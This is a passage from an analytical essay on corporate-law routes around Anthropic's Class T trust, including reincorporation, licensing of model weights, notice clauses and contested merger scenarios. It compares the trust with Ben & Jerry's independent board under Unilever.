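A Delaware company can become a corporation of another state, as Tesla did when it moved to Texas in 2024. Until August 2022, converting directly needed the consent of every stockholder, including those without a general vote. That rule would have given the trust a veto, but Delaware dropped it less than a year before Anthropic created Class T stock. A majority of the board and of the general vote is now enough, unless the charter requires more.

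If Anthropic reincorporated in another state, the trust would remain a Delaware trust with a Delaware administrative trustee. But the trust's power comes from its share, whose rights would depend on Anthropic's new charter and the new state's law. Even if the new charter copied the Class T provisions word for word, they could be weaker if that state offered less protection against removing directors or changing a class's rights.

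The four Class T directors could refuse the move, but they would have to understand how the two states' laws differ, and executives could present the change as a way to save tax or avoid lawsuits. The trustees would be wise to get their own legal advice before the board voted.

### Transferring or licensing a model

A company could get the use of Anthropic's technology without buying Anthropic. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and licensed its models. If a similar deal left Anthropic with a substantial business, Anthropic's stockholders would probably not get a vote on it. Executives might be able to sign a smaller licence without asking the board.

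Much depends on whether the other company receives the model's weights. Anthropic can keep its filters in place and cut off access if the company only sends requests to a model that Anthropic runs. A company that has the weights can remove the filters and retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse. A contract could forbid this, but Anthropic would have to discover the breach, and even if it won in court, some copies might survive.

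The trust's legal position at Anthropic would not change. The trustees could keep electing directors to oversee Anthropic's copy of the model while another company used the same model without safeguards. This may be the easiest way around the trust because it requires the fewest approvals and can happen fastest.

### What advance notice adds

Under the version of the charter described in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Anthropic had to warn the trust and give it five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock with half or more of the total voting power. This duty began in July 2024. Stein-Perlman thought he would have preferred a 2% threshold, though he did not know how inconvenient that would be.

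By September 2026 the charter also required notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model, according to loops, who does not give the capability threshold or the length of the notice. loops presumes the notice was meant to let the trust prevent a deal through its directors.

The trustees would have only five calendar days to study the deal, persuade four directors to oppose it and get the board to meet. If notice arrived on a Thursday evening, only three of those would be working days. If one director refused, the trustees would need a replacement almost immediately.

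The notice could also arrive too late to matter. The five days were counted back from the transfer of the stock, but a merger of this size would need approval from competition authorities, so months could pass between signing and completion. By the time notice was due, Anthropic might already be bound by a contract, and the buyer would probably sue if the board changed its mind.

The Class T directors would normally know about a merger long before this notice, because they would have to vote on it. Notice helps most when executives can act without the board, so it is more valuable for a transfer of model weights than for a merger. Directors who learned of a transfer five days ahead could meet and forbid it, but if they learned the day after, they could do little more than ask for the weights back.

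It is uncertain whether either notice right survived the listing. Anthropic adopted a new charter in November, and neither the cover of the S-1 nor Zinner's account of the final prospectus mentions the rights. The omission is weak evidence that Anthropic removed them, since a summary could easily leave out a notice clause. The terms are in the charter documents, which Rijo lists among exhibits 3.1 to 3.5.

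Even if Anthropic kept the clause on stock unchanged, the new share classes have made it much less useful. The Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, just below the old threshold of half, so a buyer could acquire all of them without triggering the notice, unless the clause measures voting power differently.

US securities law partly fills this gap. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares generally has to disclose it within five business days, so the trustees would learn of a large buyer when the public does. The rules do not cover someone acquiring a copy of a model.

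The listing brought some new protection against a change of control. The founders' 50.1% keeps out a hostile bidder while they remain united, and the employees' Class E votes may also help. If the protections that Popular AI mentions include the trust's right to elect directors, employees might be able to block a merger that removed that right. But if employees can vote only on charter amendments, their vote might not cover mergers, for the same reason that the trust's own separate vote might not.

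### A high bid that the Class T directors oppose

Suppose a technology company offers $120 in cash for each Anthropic share, 45% more than the offering price. The bid values Anthropic at about $2 trillion. Each co-founder's 240 million shares would be worth $28.8 billion, $8.9 billion more than at the offering price. All seven founders want to accept, but the four Class T directors think the buyer would release dangerous models.

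The board rejects the merger by four votes to three. The founders have enough stockholder votes to approve it, but Delaware law does not let them vote on a merger agreement the board has rejected.

Investors could sue the four directors for turning down so much money. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company that has decided to sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. Anthropic's directors are allowed to weigh the interests of people its technology affects as well as stockholders' financial interests, so a court would probably accept a refusal they had considered carefully. Their defense would be stronger if they recorded what they feared and why a contract with the buyer would not prevent it.

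The founders and the buyer would still have several ways to continue:

- **Win over one director.** A single Class T director who changed sides would turn the vote into four to three in favour. The buyer might offer promises about safety or a higher price to persuade one.
- **Exploit a vacancy.** With one Class T seat empty, the merger would fail on a tie, unless the chief executive's casting vote survived the listing and Dario Amodei had no conflict of interest, such as a job offer from the buyer.
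- **Override the trust.** On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders could do this with the employees' support. They could then try to replace the directors and hold another board vote.
- **Go around the board.** The buyer could offer to buy shares directly from their holders. It would end up with most of Anthropic's economic value, but the four directors could still refuse a merger.

The founders could also resign and take jobs with the buyer. The Class T directors would then keep the models but lose many of the people who knew how to improve them, particularly if other employees followed. A buyer might prefer this to a long fight over the company if it could obtain a licence or build its own models quickly.

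Jesse Fried told Gioino that having to win over the trust or its directors "can throw sand in the gears", which he meant as a drawback of the structure in a fast-moving industry. The delay is useful when a sale would remove a model's safeguards, because it gives directors time to negotiate protections and regulators and the public time to react.

### A sale that the Class T directors support

The four Class T directors might favour the same deal because they believe the buyer has better security or that Anthropic can no longer compete alone. The merger agreement would replace the charter and cancel the Class T share.

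If the founders' three directors opposed the deal, the Class T directors could pass it by four votes to three, but the founders could then defeat it with their 50.1% of the general vote. If the founders supported the deal, the Founder LLC could provide the necessary majority by itself. It could do so in writing on the day the board approved the agreement, unless the charter required a stockholders' meeting.

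The trustees might be the only people left who objected to a sale or merger. If the charter gave Class T stock a veto over harmful mergers, they could use it to block the deal. Otherwise, to stop it, they would have to replace the directors before the agreement became binding.

Replacing directors might not work either, because the trust appears to be able to replace only three of the four Class T directors freely. If it immediately replaced those three with opponents of the sale, the founders' three directors and the remaining Class T director could still approve the merger by four to three. The trustees would need that director to change sides, or would have to get whatever approval is required to replace them.

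The trustees could also leave the three seats empty to try to stop the board from acting. Under Delaware's default rule, a board of seven needs four directors present to do business. Four would remain, including the one in the restricted seat, so the board could still meet and approve the sale unless that director stayed away or the company's rules required more directors to be present.

Once stockholders had approved the merger, even an entirely new board might not be able to cancel it. The merger agreement would specify when Anthropic could withdraw and how much it would then owe the buyer. Anthropic probably could not withdraw just because the trustees had changed their minds.

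The trustees might also fail to resist the sale, and in this example the company and stockholders entitled to sue them would want it to go ahead.

The trustees would more likely bargain. They could offer to support the deal if the buyer let them elect directors of the new subsidiary or veto the release of its models. The value of these promises would depend on what happened once the buyer owned the company.

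### Ben & Jerry's after the sale to Unilever

Ben & Jerry's obtained promises of this kind in 2000. Its independent directors chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. According to Gioino, the two sides kept their disagreements private for about two decades.

The arrangement broke down publicly in 2021, when the directors refused to renew the Israeli licence. Unilever's share price fell 8% in the first week and was down by more than a fifth over the following six months. Seven US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from the company. Other factors may have caused some of the fall in the share price, but the dispute was clearly expensive for Unilever.

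In 2022, Unilever overrode the directors and permanently allowed the sales they had tried to stop. It later dismissed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, after disagreements over political issues. Unilever said it had informed the independent board, which suggests it did not think it needed the board's agreement. Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of punishing Stever for supporting the brand's activism, and co-founder Jerry Greenfield quit during the dispute.

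Unilever eventually separated from its entire ice-cream business. The independent directors had negotiated their powers with Unilever, and they now had a different parent company, which they had not chosen.

Fried called the original deal "an ill-considered arrangement" because the independent directors could impose almost any cost on Unilever and were hard to remove. But the same events show how weak such directors can be after a sale. Unilever controlled the business, so it could sign a licence or dismiss an executive and leave them to object afterwards. Rights that look strong in a merger agreement may be much weaker in practice if the directors have to enforce them against the owner.

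Anthropic's trust is in a better position for now than Ben & Jerry's independent directors, who had to deal with an owner they didn't control. Anthropic has no parent company, and the trust's four directors sit on the board that would have to approve a sale. An acquisition would make the two cases more alike, because even if the trust elected every director of an Anthropic subsidiary, that subsidiary would depend on its parent for money and computing power.

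Refusing to sell ice cream in one market divided Unilever's customers and investors, and many people saw it as a political position that a food company didn't need to take. A refusal to release a model that could help someone build a weapon might attract much wider support, including from governments, which could also make a parent company more reluctant to override the trust's directors.

On the other hand, a mistake could be much harder to correct. A parent company can buy back a licence to sell ice cream, but it cannot recall model weights once other people have copied them. So the trustees would need any promise from a buyer to take effect before the buyer received the weights. For example, the deal could leave control of access to the models with people the buyer could not dismiss.
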